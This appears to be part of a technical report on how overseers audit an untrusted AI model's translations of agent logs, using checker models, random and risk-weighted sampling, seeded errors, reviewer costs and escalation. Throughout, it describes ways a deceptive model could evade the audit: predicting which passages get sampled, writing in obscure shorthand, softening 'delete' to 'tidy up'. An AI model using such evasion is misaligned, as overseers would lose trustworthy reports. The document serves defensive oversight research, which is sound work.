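### "No checker could read this"

When no checker can read a passage, the overseer should record that as a separate outcome, because software can easily count it as agreement by accident. If a checker returns nothing, the comparer may find nothing that contradicts the suspect model. If a checker copies a phrase it can't read, such as "k7 cold", into its English version, the comparer may accept the phrase as a terse version of the suspect model's translation.

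Suppose the suspect model renders 10,000 passages and no checker can read 1,000 of them. It misrenders 1% of the readable passages and 5% of the unreadable ones. As in the earlier example, the check flags 72% of misrenderings and 5% of sound renderings, but only in passages that a checker can read. (These figures are invented.)

| Outcome | Passages | Misrenderings among them |
|---|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 510 | 65 |
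| Renderings agree | 8,490 | 25 |
| No checker could read it | 1,000 | 50 |

Two thirds of the misrenderings that escape a flag are in the tenth of passages that only the suspect model can read well. If the overseer counted those passages as agreement, reported agreement would rise from 85% to 95%, and the share of misrenderings among the "agreed" passages would rise from 0.3% to 0.8%. Agents could also get anything past the audit by writing it in sufficiently obscure shorthand.

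Counting these passages as disagreements would also be a mistake, because no second translator has read them. The flag rate would then mix unread passages with actual disagreements, and it couldn't be used to judge either the suspect model or the threshold.

The overseer can't rely on checkers to report when they can't read a passage. In one of Datta and colleagues' examples, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model correctly named the seat of a Texas county in English and German, but gave one wrong town in Hindi and another in Bengali. It is safer to test each checker on passages of known meaning in each language or code. If a checker fails, the overseer should treat that whole language or code as unreadable for it, even if its English is fluent.

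The record should also give the reason other models couldn't read the passage well, because the remedy depends on it. If earlier messages are missing, the overseer can look for them. If a safety filter blocked the passage, another provider may accept it. If no other available model can read the language well, the overseer can keep the source text and try again when a better model appears.

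## How people sample and review the renderings

People have to read some unflagged passages, because that is the only way to find errors that all the models share. In the running example, 28 misrenderings remain among the 9,433 unflagged passages. The comparison missed about 18 of them. The checking translator repeated the other ten, so there was no difference to detect.

Adding more models would not always help. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) had people and four models from different developers score the same translations. The team estimated that about 60% of the translations into Egyptian Arabic were in Modern Standard Arabic instead. The instructions required a score of zero for such translations. The human reviewers consistently gave them zero, but all four models consistently gave them high scores. The error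 was in the language variety rather than the meaning, but an audit that relied on those four models would have missed it.

The overseer can use simple probability to work out how many passages people should read. How much those people will notice is less certain, because the evidence comes from reviewers of ordinary translations, not from audits of a model that misleads on purpose.

### What a sample of 300 can show

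In a simple random sample, every unflagged passage has the same chance of selection. Let *p* be the share of these passages that are misrenderings, *d* the reviewer sensitivity (the share of misrenderings that a reviewer notices when shown them) and *n* the number of passages in the sample. A passage picked at random is a misrendering that the reviewer notices with probability *p* · *d*. The chance that *n* passages produce no find at all is (1 − *p* · *d*)ⁿ, so

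chance of at least one find = 1 − (1 − *p* · *d*)ⁿ.

The misrendering rate *p* is about 0.3% (28 in 9,433 passages). Reviewers who check a sample of 300 passages therefore have a 59% chance of finding at least one misrendering if they notice every one in the sample, and a 51% chance if they notice 80% of them. Their chances of finding at least one of the ten errors that the checking translator repeated are only 27% and 22%.

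So a clean sample of 300 is an ordinary result even when dozens of misrenderings remain. The overseer can still use it to put a ceiling on the error rate by asking how high *p* could be before a clean sample became surprising. If "surprising" means a chance of 5%, then (1 − *p* · *d*)ⁿ = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, which gives

upper bound on *p* ≈ 3 / (*n* · *d*).

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If perfect reviewers find no misrenderings in 300 passages, the overseer can say with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of the unflagged passages are misrenderings. If the reviewers' sensitivity is 0.8, the bound rises to 1.25%, or 118 passages, which is more than four times the true number. The 3 in the formula becomes 4.7 if the reviewers find one misrendering and 6.3 if they find two.

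| Reviewer sensitivity | Chance of a find in 300 | Upper bound after no finds | Sample needed for a 95% chance of a find |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 59% | 1.0% | about 1,000 |
| 80% | 51% | 1.25% | about 1,260 |
| 56% | 39% | 1.8% | about 1,800 |

Professional translators caught only 56% of the planted errors in one experiment, so the last row is not overly pessimistic. At a sensitivity of 0.8, reviewers would have to check 3,750 unflagged passages and find no misrenderings before the overseer could claim that fewer than one in a thousand is misrendered.

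A larger sample also can't reveal a kind of error that reviewers never notice. Reviewers might catch 80% of misrenderings because they have an 80% chance of noticing each one, or because they always notice four of five equally common kinds and never notice the fifth. The formula gives the same answer in both cases, but in the second, reviewers will miss the fifth kind no matter how many renderings they read.

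### Stratified and risk-weighted samples

A simple random sample can include very few passages from a small group. If 200 of the unflagged passages are in Urdu, a sample of 300 will include about six of them. In stratified sampling, the overseer divides the passages into groups, such as languages or types of record, and draws a set number from each. Thellmann and colleagues did this for their translated test questions, drawing 25 at random in each of nine languages, with fixed quotas for each set of questions. They also filtered out very short items, which an overseer shouldn't do, because an agent can order a deletion in two words.

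In risk-weighted sampling, the overseer gives passages a higher chance of selection if a misrendering is more likely or would do more harm. Good candidates are passages that mention deletion, passwords or auditors, contain an ambiguous word such as *Protokoll*, or have a disagreement score just below the threshold.

Suppose, hypothetically, that 1,433 of the unflagged passages look risky and contain 18 of the 28 misrenderings, while the other 8,000 contain 10. If the overseer draws 150 passages from each group, reviewers who miss nothing have an 88% chance of finding at least one misrendering, compared with 59% for a simple random sample of 300 passages.

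The raw error rate in such a sample is too high, because risky passages are overrepresented. To correct it, the overseer counts each find in inverse proportion to its chance of selection, π:

estimated misrenderings = Σ over finds of 1 / (π · *d*).

Each risky passage had a 150 in 1,433 chance of selection, so each misrendering found in that group counts as about 9.6. Ordinary passages had a 150 in 8,000 chance, so each misrendering found among them counts as about 53. If perfect reviewers find two misrenderings among the risky passages and none among the ordinary ones, the raw rate is 2 in 300, or 0.67%, while the weighted estimate is 19 misrenderings, or 0.20% of the 9,433 passages. The weighted estimate is unbiased, meaning that over many repeated samples it would average 28, the true number. The correction works only if the overseer records every passage's chance of selection and no chance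 is zero.

Any single estimate can still be far off: finding one more misrendering among the ordinary passages would raise it from 19 to 72. The design also gives the overseer a looser upper limit on misrenderings in the ordinary group. If all 150 passages sampled there are clean, the rule of three puts the limit at 2%, or 160 misrenderings, whereas a clean simple random sample of 300 would have put the limit for the whole unflagged set at about 94. An overseer who wants to catch a misrendering should spend most of the reading on risky passages, but a good part of the sample should stay simple and random if the overseer has to report an error rate.

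### Keeping the choice unpredictable

If the suspect model can predict which passages people will read, it can translate those honestly and distort the rest. The reviewers would then find no distortions, and the rule of three would give false assurance, because it is valid only for a random sample.

Convenient ways of picking passages to review are often predictable. *Languages Still Left Behind* (Taguchi, Mai and colleagues, 2025) checked a translation benchmark by having speakers review the first 50 sentences in each language. That was reasonable for a benchmark, because the translators had no reason to expect that those sentences would be checked. In an audit, a model that knew the rule could pass by translating only those sentences correctly. Reviewing every thirtieth passage has the same weakness.

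The overseer should draw the sample only after the suspect model has delivered all its renderings and can no longer change them. The random numbers should come from a source outside the model's reach, and the list of chosen passages should be stored where none of the agents can open it. Saving the random seed (the number that starts the random draw) lets someone else confirm later that nobody picked the passages by hand. In repeated audits, the suspect model shouldn't learn which passages people read last time, since it could work out the pattern.

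Even without a leak, a capable model can partly predict the risk weights, because it can guess that people worry about deletions and passwords. In the example above, a model that moved all 28 misrenderings into the ordinary group would lower the chance of finding one from 88% to 41%. A simple random sample would give a better chance than 41%, but the chance would be zero if the overseer had skipped the ordinary passages.

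### Who can review

A reviewer has to read the source language well. In Xiao and colleagues' study of 452 museum visitors, those who saw misleading translations were more likely to report comparing the Spanish with the English, but comparing did not help those whose Spanish was weak.

Readers who don't know the other language can judge translations better with help, but not well enough to check an untrusted model. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, asked 73 English speakers to judge Spanish translations of COVID-19 guidance. Each participant saw 20 translations, half of them unsafe, and decided whether to share each one or send it to a bilingual reader first, then decided again with one of four aids. Back-translations and tables comparing answers to the same questions from both versions helped most. Written comments from a model helped less, and highlighted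 errors gave no significant improvement. Comments and highlights also led more people to abandon a correct answer.

The participants recognised good translations more reliably than bad ones, but an audit depends more on recognising the bad ones. Their task was also easier in one respect than an English-speaking overseer's, because they could read the original and only the translation was foreign to them. Every aid came from a model, so an overseer can't rely on any of them to reveal an error that all the models share. The aids could still help an overseer decide what to send to a bilingual reviewer first.

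Testing reviewers seems worthwhile. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) required applicants to have a degree in linguistics or translation and substantial experience. Thirteen people then passed an interview and a test in which they corrected sample translations that required them to check facts and read the context.

### How reviewers mark errors and how long they take

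Translation researchers now often use error span annotation. The reviewer compares the translation with the source text, highlights each faulty phrase, marks it as minor or major, and then scores the whole passage from 0 to 100. This is faster than the older MQM framework because reviewers don't have to classify each error from a long list of types. In *Error Span Annotation* (2024), which introduced the method, reviewers took a median of 29 seconds per paragraph, compared with 38 under MQM. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues used it with professional annotators for all but two of the language pairs that people judged in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (2025).

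For an audit, the reviewer only has to record whether the rendering changes the meaning in a way that matters, where, and how badly. A score for overall quality adds little. But the form must let reviewers mark omissions, for instance by highlighting the missing content in the source text, as the interface built by Popov and colleagues allows.

Reported review times vary more than tenfold. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) timed professional translators on passages averaging 18 words. In *Pearmut*, Zouhar and Kocmi (2026) had ten bilingual speakers review 540 translations into seven languages, using two interfaces. Popov and colleagues compared annotators from the WMT competition, their in-house reviewers, and the 13 professional translators, who used a more detailed form with ten main error types and five severity levels.

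| Reviewers | Method | Time per passage |
|---|---|---:|
| WMT annotators (Popov and colleagues) | Error span annotation | 34 seconds |
| Professional translators (Zouhar and colleagues) | Error span annotation | 58 seconds |
| Bilingual speakers (Zouhar and Kocmi) | Error span annotation | 124 or 145 seconds |
| In-house reviewers (Popov and colleagues) | Error span annotation | 2.5 minutes |
| Professional translators (Popov and colleagues) | Detailed form | 6.3 minutes |

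Some of the variation comes from the length and difficulty of the passages. The professionals in the last row took a median of 3.8 minutes on a social media post and 14.4 minutes on a news passage. Reviewing 300 passages would take under three hours at the WMT pace, about 12 hours at the in-house reviewers' pace and about 32 hours at the professionals' pace.

The slower groups marked many more errors. The professionals marked 4.66 errors per passage, the in-house reviewers 3.34 and the WMT annotators 0.65. The WMT annotators marked only 21% of the errors that the professionals marked. The study can't show how much of the difference is due to time, because the groups also differed in skill and training, and the professionals used a different form. But the in-house reviewers used nearly the same procedure as the WMT annotators and marked five times as many errors.

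The in-house reviewers marked almost as many major errors, the kind that matter most to an overseer, as the professionals did (1.68 per passage against 1.74). Very roughly, that is 41 major errors per hour for the in-house group, 23 for the WMT annotators and 17 for the professionals. Careful bilingual review at two or three minutes per passage may therefore be a better use of time than quicker or slower review. However, the in-house reviewers marked only about half of the errors of all kinds that the professionals marked, so the similar totals for major errors don't mean that both groups caught the same ones.

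### Measuring sensitivity with seeded errors

The overseer can't measure *d* by watching reviewers work, because nobody knows which misrenderings they missed. The usual solution is to plant, or seed, known errors among the passages and count how many the reviewers mark.

Zouhar and colleagues included 12 such checks in every 100 passages when professional translators reviewed English-to-German translations. The reviewers marked the planted error in 56% of cases, and in 71% when an AI system had already highlighted other suspected errors in the text. The planted errors were obvious. In the paper's example, a sentence about a postponed meeting breaks off into "squirrels are never".

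The reviewers had probably noticed more than they marked. Each also saw the uncorrupted version at another point, and without AI help they scored the corrupted version lower in 86% of cases. If a reviewer senses a problem but doesn't record it, the overseer won't learn about it, so a review form should have a box for "something seems wrong here" as well as a place to mark exact phrases.

The errors planted to test an audit, called seeds, should be subtle rather than obviously out of place. The overseer can take renderings that people have already confirmed, drop a "not", soften "delete" to "tidy up" or remove a clause about an auditor, and mix the altered versions in with the rest. Someone must keep a list of the seeds so that they don't end up in the final record. A seed only measures sensitivity to errors like itself, so each kind of misrendering the overseer worries about should have its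 own seeds and its own estimate of *d*.

At 12 seeds per 100 passages, a review of 300 passages contains 36 seeds. If reviewers catch 80% of them, their true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 93%. With 100 seeds, the range narrows to about 72% to 88%. Using the low end of the range in the rule of three is safer. With 36 seeds, this would raise the bound after 300 clean passages from 1.25% to 1.5%.

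Seeds may also help reviewers stay alert. In the running example, only about one in 340 unflagged passages is a misrendering, and people who find nothing for hours may stop looking. Mixing flagged and unflagged passages, without telling reviewers which is which, should help for the same reason.

Zouhar and colleagues found that reviewers rarely added errors to passages where the AI system had found none. They suggest skipping those passages, which would cut the work by up to 24% and hardly change the ranking of translation systems. An overseer should not skip them in an audit, where people read unflagged passages because the models may be wrong.

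### How far reviewers agree

Reviewers often disagree about what is wrong with a translation. Almaghout and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha,

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance),

which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Researchers commonly treat 0.667 as the lowest value that supports even tentative conclusions. On the WMT data from 2025, reviewers' scores fell below it for nearly every language pair and type of text. The main exception was Egyptian Arabic, where agreement was above 0.9 because everyone gave zero to the translations in the wrong variety. Agreement was remarkably low for Maasai, which has few trained reviewers or written resources. The team warns that 0.667 may be unrealistic for a task this subjective.

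The team also counted how often two reviewers' highlighted phrases overlapped. An F1 of 1 would mean that every phrase one reviewer marked overlapped with one that the other marked:

| Type of error | MQM, 2023 data | Error span annotation, 2025 data |
|---|---:|---:|
| Any error | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| Major | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| Minor | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Missing content | 0.36 | 0.20 |

The row for missing content should worry an overseer. Human reviewers and models that mark errors should both get a separate question about what the English leaves out.

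An audit doesn't need reviewers to agree on exactly where an error starts and ends. In *LQM*, two annotators reviewed each of 377 items. The characters they highlighted overlapped with an F1 of 0.76, but F1 was only 0.44 when the phrases had to match exactly, so they usually saw the same problem but marked different start or end points. They agreed less well on how serious an error was, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.43 (like alpha, kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement).

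Reviewers can disagree even when the question is simpler. To prepare their experiment, Ki and colleagues asked five bilingual annotators whether each of 40 Spanish translations was safe to share. Agreement was only moderate (kappa 0.449), even though this was a yes-or-no question about errors the researchers had planted. The researchers kept the 20 translations with the highest agreement. An overseer can't discard the difficult passages, so the instructions should define in advance what counts as a change of meaning and include examples from the same kind of records.

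Poor agreement can also reveal a careless reviewer. For translations from English into Hindi and Thai, Almaghout and colleagues found almost no agreement between two rounds of human review, while Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed much better with one round than with the other. They suggest using models to find rounds that need a closer look. In an audit, however, a reviewer who keeps disagreeing with the models may have noticed an error the models share, so seeded errors are a fairer test of the reviewer.

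### Reviewers' mistakes and false finds

Human translators also make mistakes, and sometimes serious ones. Taguchi and colleagues checked FLORES+, a widely used benchmark of human translations from English whose creators claim a quality score above 90%. One native speaker of each language, also fluent in English, reviewed 50 sentences:

| Language | Correct | With a critical error |
|---|---:|---:|
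| Japanese | 34 | 4 |
| Asante Twi | 27 | 0 |
| South Azerbaijani | 12 | 1 |
| Jinghpaw | 1 | 13 |

Many of the errors were small. In South Azerbaijani, 29 sentences had spelling errors, and the reviewer traced many of these to a single missing character. But 18 of the 200 sentences had errors that made them unfit for use. One English sentence said police had asked protesters to move back onto the pavement, but the Jinghpaw version had someone telling people to organise the houses that blocked the way. Some of the verdicts may be too harsh, since each language had only one reviewer. Translating a technical sentence into Jinghpaw is also harder than translating an agent's German into English.

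Popov and colleagues found something similar in a language with many professional translators. Their reviewers rated the human translation best of eight for fluency, but rated two AI systems above it for accuracy. A human translation is therefore evidence of what the source text means, but the overseer shouldn't assume it is correct.

False reports distort the estimated error rate most for unflagged passages, because real misrenderings are so rare among them. Suppose reviewers notice 80% of misrenderings but also wrongly report 1% of sound passages. If the true error rate is 0.3%, the overseer should expect a sample of 300 to produce 0.7 real finds and three false ones. Counting all of them would put the error rate at about 1.2%, four times the true figure. A second bilingual reviewer should therefore check every reported misrendering before it enters the estimate, which takes little time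 because there are only a few.

### Translating before looking

Reviewers, like the checking translator, should read the source text alone and write down what it means before they see the suspect model's English translation. Otherwise they may accept "tidy up the log" as a loose translation of *löschen* ("delete").

The evidence for this order is indirect. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025), in *MQM Re-Annotation*, gave professional translators a translation with errors already marked and asked them to correct the marks. The researchers had secretly added false marks to phrases that none of three earlier reviewers had faulted. The translators left 13% of the false marks unchanged for Chinese-to-English and 25% for English-to-German. Individual reviewers varied widely. The median English-to-German reviewer kept 13.5%, but one kept 78.8%. If professionals sometimes accept a false mark because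 it is already on the page, they may accept a slanted translation for the same reason.

Reviewers would take too long to write a full translation of every passage in a large sample. For most passages, they would only need to note who did what, whether the text affirms or denies it, any numbers, and any stated reason. They can save full translations for the passages with the highest risk weights. They should see the surrounding lines from the logs, but not the checking translator's version, which may contain the same error as the suspect model's.

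### Reviewing some passages twice

Riley and colleagues also found that translators marked 30% to 41% more errors when they returned to their own reviews. When they worked on a colleague's review, they marked 55% to 59% more and deleted 21% to 25% of the existing marks. If the second reviewer's list is right, the first reviewer had found only about 56% to 59% of the errors, close to the 56% that Zouhar and colleagues measured with planted errors. These figures cover errors of every severity in news articles, so reviewers could well catch a larger share of reversed facts.

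Riley and colleagues found that reviews by separate sets of people agreed better after a second round, so the additional marks were not just noise. For English-to-German, the F1 for highlighted characters rose from 0.32 to as much as 0.39.

Still, reviewing every passage twice is a poor way to search for rare misrenderings. In the running example, two independent reviewers who each notice 80% of misrenderings would together notice 96% if they read the same passages. They would have a 58% chance of finding at least one if both read the same sample of 300 passages, and a 76% chance if each read a different 300.

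Double review of a subset is more useful for measuring sensitivity, provided that neither reviewer sees the other's marks. Suppose two reviewers read the same 200 flagged passages, of which about 25 are misrendered. Each confirms 20 misrenderings, and 16 are on both lists. The first reviewer noticed 16 of the second reviewer's 20, which suggests a sensitivity of 0.8. The same figures give an estimate of the total:

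total misrenderings ≈ (first reviewer's finds × second reviewer's finds) / finds in common,

or 20 × 20 / 16 = 25. Flagged passages are the right place for this, because 200 unflagged ones would probably contain no misrendering at all.

The estimate is too optimistic if both reviewers miss errors in the same difficult passages. Flagged misrenderings may also be easier to notice than unflagged ones. The overseer can check the estimate against the share of seeded errors the reviewers catch. If they appear to notice 80% of misrenderings but catch only half of the seeded errors, the overseer should use the lower figure.

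## Escalation and what it costs

A flagged passage can go to another model, then to one or two people, and finally to whoever decides what to do. Later steps are usually slower and more expensive, so the overseer needs a rule for when to stop escalating. The prices in this section come from price lists and surveys of translators. One 2026 study estimated how many translation errors people would find with limited review. Nobody seems to have timed or priced the whole sequence in an audit of an untrusted model.

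### The steps

| Step | What it adds | Likely delay | Cost per passage |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Model from a further family | Another reading, to help order the queue | Seconds to hours | Usually under 10 cents |
| Bilingual reviewer | A person's reading of the source text | Hours to days | $5 |
| Second bilingual reviewer | A check on the first reviewer's verdict | Another day or so | $5 |
| Specialist | What a term refers to, or whether an event happened | Days | $50 |
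| Decision to hold or act | A limit on the damage | Minutes, if someone is on duty | A pause, or a mistake |

The delays are rough guesses. The prices are based on five minutes of a reviewer's time at $60 an hour and 20 minutes of a specialist's time at $150 an hour.

The additional model follows the same rules as the checking translator and comes from a third model family. If it also writes "delete" where the suspect model wrote "tidy up", the passage moves to the front of the queue.

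An independent model's agreement with the suspect model is a weaker reason to close a flag, because models can agree with one another without agreeing with people. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of European human rights cases, compared three AI judges with three human annotators. The AI judges agreed with one another more about how comprehensive the reasoning was (alpha 0.41) than the human annotators did (0.09). Each AI judge's scores correlated weakly with the average human score (0.16 to 0.33). The human annotators agreed too little to provide a firm standard, but the AI judges' agreement still wasn't evidence that they were right.

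The first bilingual reviewer can mark a passage as sound, misrendered or uncertain. Passages marked misrendered or uncertain go to a second reviewer. Riley and colleagues found that second reviews catch many missed errors, so the second reviewer should also get some passages that the first marked sound.

A specialist, such as an engineer who knows the server, is useful when the difficulty isn't the language.

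Someone then has to decide whether to hold or act. Holding means not relying on the translation, and perhaps pausing the agents, until the dispute is settled. Acting could mean securing the log as if the worse reading were true, or accepting the translation and letting work continue. The overseer should decide in advance what to do by default if nobody resolves a dispute in time. Holding is the safer default for critical differences.

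### What model calls and reviewers cost

A check by a further model might use 3,000 tokens of input (the passage, the lines around it and instructions) and 1,000 tokens of output, including any reasoning that the provider charges for. At the rates in OpenAI's *Pricing*, that gives:

| Model | Input / output price per million tokens | One passage | 567 flags | 10,000 passages |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
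| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | 8 cents | $45 | $800 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $4 / $20 | 3.2 cents | $18 | $320 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $2 / $12 | 1.8 cents | $10 | $180 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 / $1.20 | 0.2 cents | $1 | $18 |

Sol's price is promotional and will last at least until 21 November 2026. Work that can wait for batch processing costs half as much. An overseer auditing an OpenAI model would need another company's model, but the price may be similar. Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens for Claude Opus 5.5 to reread stored input. That is a twentieth of the normal rate, which implies that new input costs $4 per million tokens, the same as Sol.

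Long context can make a model more expensive to use. If a note in agents' shorthand makes sense only with 300,000 tokens of earlier log, reading that log once with GPT-5.5 costs about $3, more than half the price of a human review. Rereading the same log from storage costs about 30 cents, so checking all the flags from one log together saves money. Volume can also raise the total cost, as it did for the Hugging Face investigators, who used about $400,000 worth of model time.

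The $60 rate is on the high side for reviewers. The American Translators Association's *ATA Compensation Survey, Sixth Edition* (2022) gives median freelance rates of $40 to $50 an hour for editing translations into English, though some translators charge $150. Those figures are for 2019 and are often based on fewer than 30 people per language. *Survey on rates, pricing methods, and income satisfaction* (Girletti and Lefer, 2025) found mean rates of roughly €30 to €57 an hour among Belgian freelancers, depending on the language pair and type of client. Neither survey covers people with the security clearance or technical knowledge that an audit might require.

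Belgian agencies paid for revision by the word about as often as by the hour. The word rate was typically €0.03 to €0.05 per source word. At €0.05, a reviewer would earn 90 cents for an 18-word passage. Someone who spent five minutes on it would make under €11 an hour, so payment by the word would encourage reviewers to skip the context. Hourly pay suits an audit better, and reviewers prefer it. Almost 90% of the Belgian respondents were satisfied with hourly billing for revision, compared with fewer than half for word rates.

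### Which passages are worth reading

In the running example, the check flags 567 of 10,000 passages, and a reviewer notices 80% of the misrenderings in the passages they read. At $5 a passage, the overseer has these choices:

| What people read | Passages | Cost | Misrenderings found |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flags only | 567 | $2,835 | about 58 |
| Flags and a random 300 others | 867 | $4,335 | about 58 |
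| Everything | 10,000 | $50,000 | about 80 |

The random sample finds less than one additional misrendering on average. Reading everything finds about 22 more misrenderings than the middle option but costs $45,665 more.

To decide whether a passage is worth reading, let *p* be the chance that it is misrendered, *d* the reviewer sensitivity and *L* the loss the overseer avoids by finding the misrendering. Review pays when

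*p* × *d* × *L* > cost of review.

For a flagged passage, *p* is 72/567, or 12.7%, so the break-even loss is $5 / (0.127 × 0.8), or about $49. For an unflagged passage, *p* is 28/9,433, and the break-even loss is $2,106. If reviewers charged $40 an hour, the break-even loss for a flagged passage would fall to $33, and at $150 an hour it would rise to $123.

*L* varies far more than the price of review. A mistranslated status line may cost nothing, while a mistranslated instruction about passwords could cost $100,000. At $100,000, spending $5 to review a passage is worthwhile even if the chance of a mistranslation is only one in 16,000, so people should read every such passage. But *L* includes only the loss that a discovery can still prevent. If the agent deleted the log last week, finding the mistranslation may help the investigation but won't restore the log.

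The same rule can be used to decide when a further model can safely close flags. Suppose, with invented figures, that the further model agrees with the suspect model on 80% of the false alarms and 15% of the real misrenderings. Closing the 407 flags on which they agree would save $2,034 of human review and lose about nine finds, or $235 saved per lost find. The overseer could let the further model close flags on routine passages where a misrendering would cost less than $235, and send the rest to a person.

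### What random checks are worth

An overseer can check a random sample of unflagged passages to find out whether the estimated number of misrenderings among them is badly wrong. By the break-even rule, the sample is worth the money only if each misrendering costs more than $2,106. But that threshold is based on there being 28 misrenderings among the unflagged passages, and nobody knows that number in a real audit.

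If each misrendering causes a $1,000 loss and 0.3% of unflagged passages are misrendered, reading the remaining 9,133 would cost about $24,000 more than it saved. If the true rate were 2%, reading them would save about $100,000 after paying the reviewers. The overseer could read 300 at random and continue with the rest after finding three or more misrenderings. That would happen 86% of the time if the true rate were 2%, and about 4% of the time if it were 0.3%.

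Even if the overseer thought the higher rate had only a 5% chance of being true, this plan would save about $3,500 on average, after allowing for the times it led to unnecessary reading. The sample costs $1,500. With a 1% chance, the expected saving would be about zero, so the sample wouldn't pay for itself. It might still be worthwhile if the overseer had to report an error rate to someone else.

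### Pali translations under a review budget

Metzger (2026), in *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?*, tested ways of choosing which translations people should read when they have time for only a few. (Metzger also led the earlier audit of Pali translations, but this is a separate experiment.) DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3.6 Plus and Grok 4.3 each translated 15,493 Pali passages, giving 46,479 translations. The study compared five signals that don't need a human translation:

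- source novelty, which measures how rare and unformulaic the Pali is
- the distance between the embeddings of the Pali and the English
- peer disagreement, the distance between one model's English and the average of the other two
- back-translation, with GPT-5.5 turning the English back into Pali
- GEMBA, in which models read the Pali and the English and score the translation from 0 to 100

GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each labelled 3,000 translations as valid, a minor error or a major error, with access to a published English translation. By majority vote, 207 had major errors. The sample deliberately included many risky passages. After correcting for that, Metzger estimated that 2.9% of all the translations had major errors.

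The first table gives estimates for the full set if people read the 20% that each signal ranks as riskiest. The row for random review is derived from the 2.9% estimate, and a simple check for unusual length is another baseline.

| How people choose what to read | Major errors caught | Share of reviewed translations with a major error |
|---|---:|---:|
| At random | 20% | 2.9% |
| Odd length | 25.9% | 3.8% |
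| Distance between Pali and English | 36.5% | 5.4% |
| Peer disagreement | 40.9% | 6.0% |
| Source novelty | 48.7% | 7.1% |
| Novelty and peer disagreement combined | 60.6% | 8.9% |

All the signals beat both baselines. If review costs $5 a passage and reviewers miss nothing, using the combined score would cost about $56 per major error found, compared with about $170 for random review. The 60.6% figure is probably a little optimistic because the weights were chosen using the same labels. On passages not used to choose the weights, the average was 54.9%.

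Peer disagreement did worse than source novelty, even though it is the signal closest to an audit's and novelty ignores the translation. But embedding distance is a crude measure of disagreement, and a comparer that looks for reversed negations and missing clauses might do better. Novelty also wouldn't help against a model that misleads on purpose, because such a model can mislead in an ordinary sentence.

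Back-translation added little to novelty and peer disagreement. On the 3,000 labelled translations, at a 20% budget, those two together caught 71.0% of major errors, and adding back-translation raised that to 72.5%. Back-translation alone caught 67.1%. In a small trial, the quality estimator COMETKiwi ranked the translations barely better than chance.

GEMBA did best. Metzger tried a strong panel of scorers and a panel of the translators' peers, which consisted of the translating models and Kimi K2.6, with no model scoring its own work. As a check on the AI labels, Metzger, who has formal training in Pali, also labelled 500 translations by hand. These are the shares of major errors caught at each budget:

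| Scorers | Source of the labels | 5% read | 10% read | 20% read |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Strong panel | Three AI models | 59.4% | 81.6% | 94.7% |
| Peer panel | Three AI models | 43.5% | 61.4% | 79.2% |
| Strong panel | Metzger | 24.2% | 47.3% | 73.6% |
| Peer panel | Metzger | 18.7% | 36.3% | 56.0% |

The figures in the first row overstate the strong panel's performance because its three models also supplied the labels. The rows with Metzger's labels avoid this problem but make GEMBA look worse than it was. Metzger found 91 major errors in the 500 translations, so reading 50 translations (10%) could catch at most 55% of the errors. The strong panel's top 50 contained 43. Both samples also overrepresent difficult cases, so these percentages aren't comparable to the estimates for the full set.

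The gap between the panels matters more for an audit, because the scores were most useful when the scorers were stronger than the translators. An overseer checking a very capable suspect model may have no stronger model to use.

Errors that a model makes confidently are especially hard to prioritise for review. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested similar review budgets on financial questions. With enough time to review 20% of the answers, methods that used only the model's outputs caught 7–25% of the confident errors, while random review would catch about 20%. Detectors that read the model's internal numbers caught 26–40%. Without access to those numbers, an overseer shouldn't choose which passages to review by the suspect model's apparent uncertainty.

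### AI judges that pass cases to people

Some researchers build the decision to escalate into the AI judge. *Trust or Escalate* (2024) describes a cascade that starts with a weaker model and switches to a stronger one when the weaker model's confidence is low. The cascade often agreed with people more reliably than the strongest model did alone, and it cost less to run.

Two papers from August 2026 extend the idea. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, the judge checks a factual answer and gives a verdict if its confidence is high enough. Otherwise it looks up evidence and tries again, and a person takes over if its confidence is still too low. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* covers choices among several answers. The judge narrows them to a shortlist that very probably contains the one people would prefer, then picks one or abstains. An overseer with several translations of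 the same passage could use the second design.

All three come with mathematical guarantees. The user sets a limit, such as 1%, on how often accepted verdicts may be wrong or differ from people's. People label a set of calibration cases, and software uses these to choose how confident the judge must be for its verdict to be accepted. The guarantee holds even if the judge is bad, but a bad judge abstains more often, which leaves more work for people.

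These guarantees require calibration cases that are statistically similar to the later ones. If an overseer calibrated on 1,000 German status reports and then encountered a new shorthand, the guarantee would no longer hold. It would also fail if the suspect model behaved well during calibration and changed afterwards. Random checks during the audit would help reveal either problem, but the original guarantee wouldn't cover it.

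By the rule of three, supporting a 1% limit takes about 300 accepted calibration cases with no errors, or 375 if reviewers notice only 80% of misrenderings. At $5 each, labeling them adds $1,500 to $1,875 to the cost before the judge has saved any work.

A 1% limit is also looser than it sounds. The 9,433 unflagged passages in the example already meet it, even though they contain 28 misrenderings. Because the limit applies to the average across passages, all 28 could be in passages about deleted logs. Separate limits for each kind of passage would be safer, but each limit would need its own labelled cases.

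### Too many flags and too little time

With the Pali signals other than GEMBA and back-translation, 76–88% of the translations that people would read at a 20% budget had no errors. Reviewers would read three to seven sound translations for every one with even a minor error. The study didn't measure how this affects their attention, but extra flags could plausibly make them less attentive.

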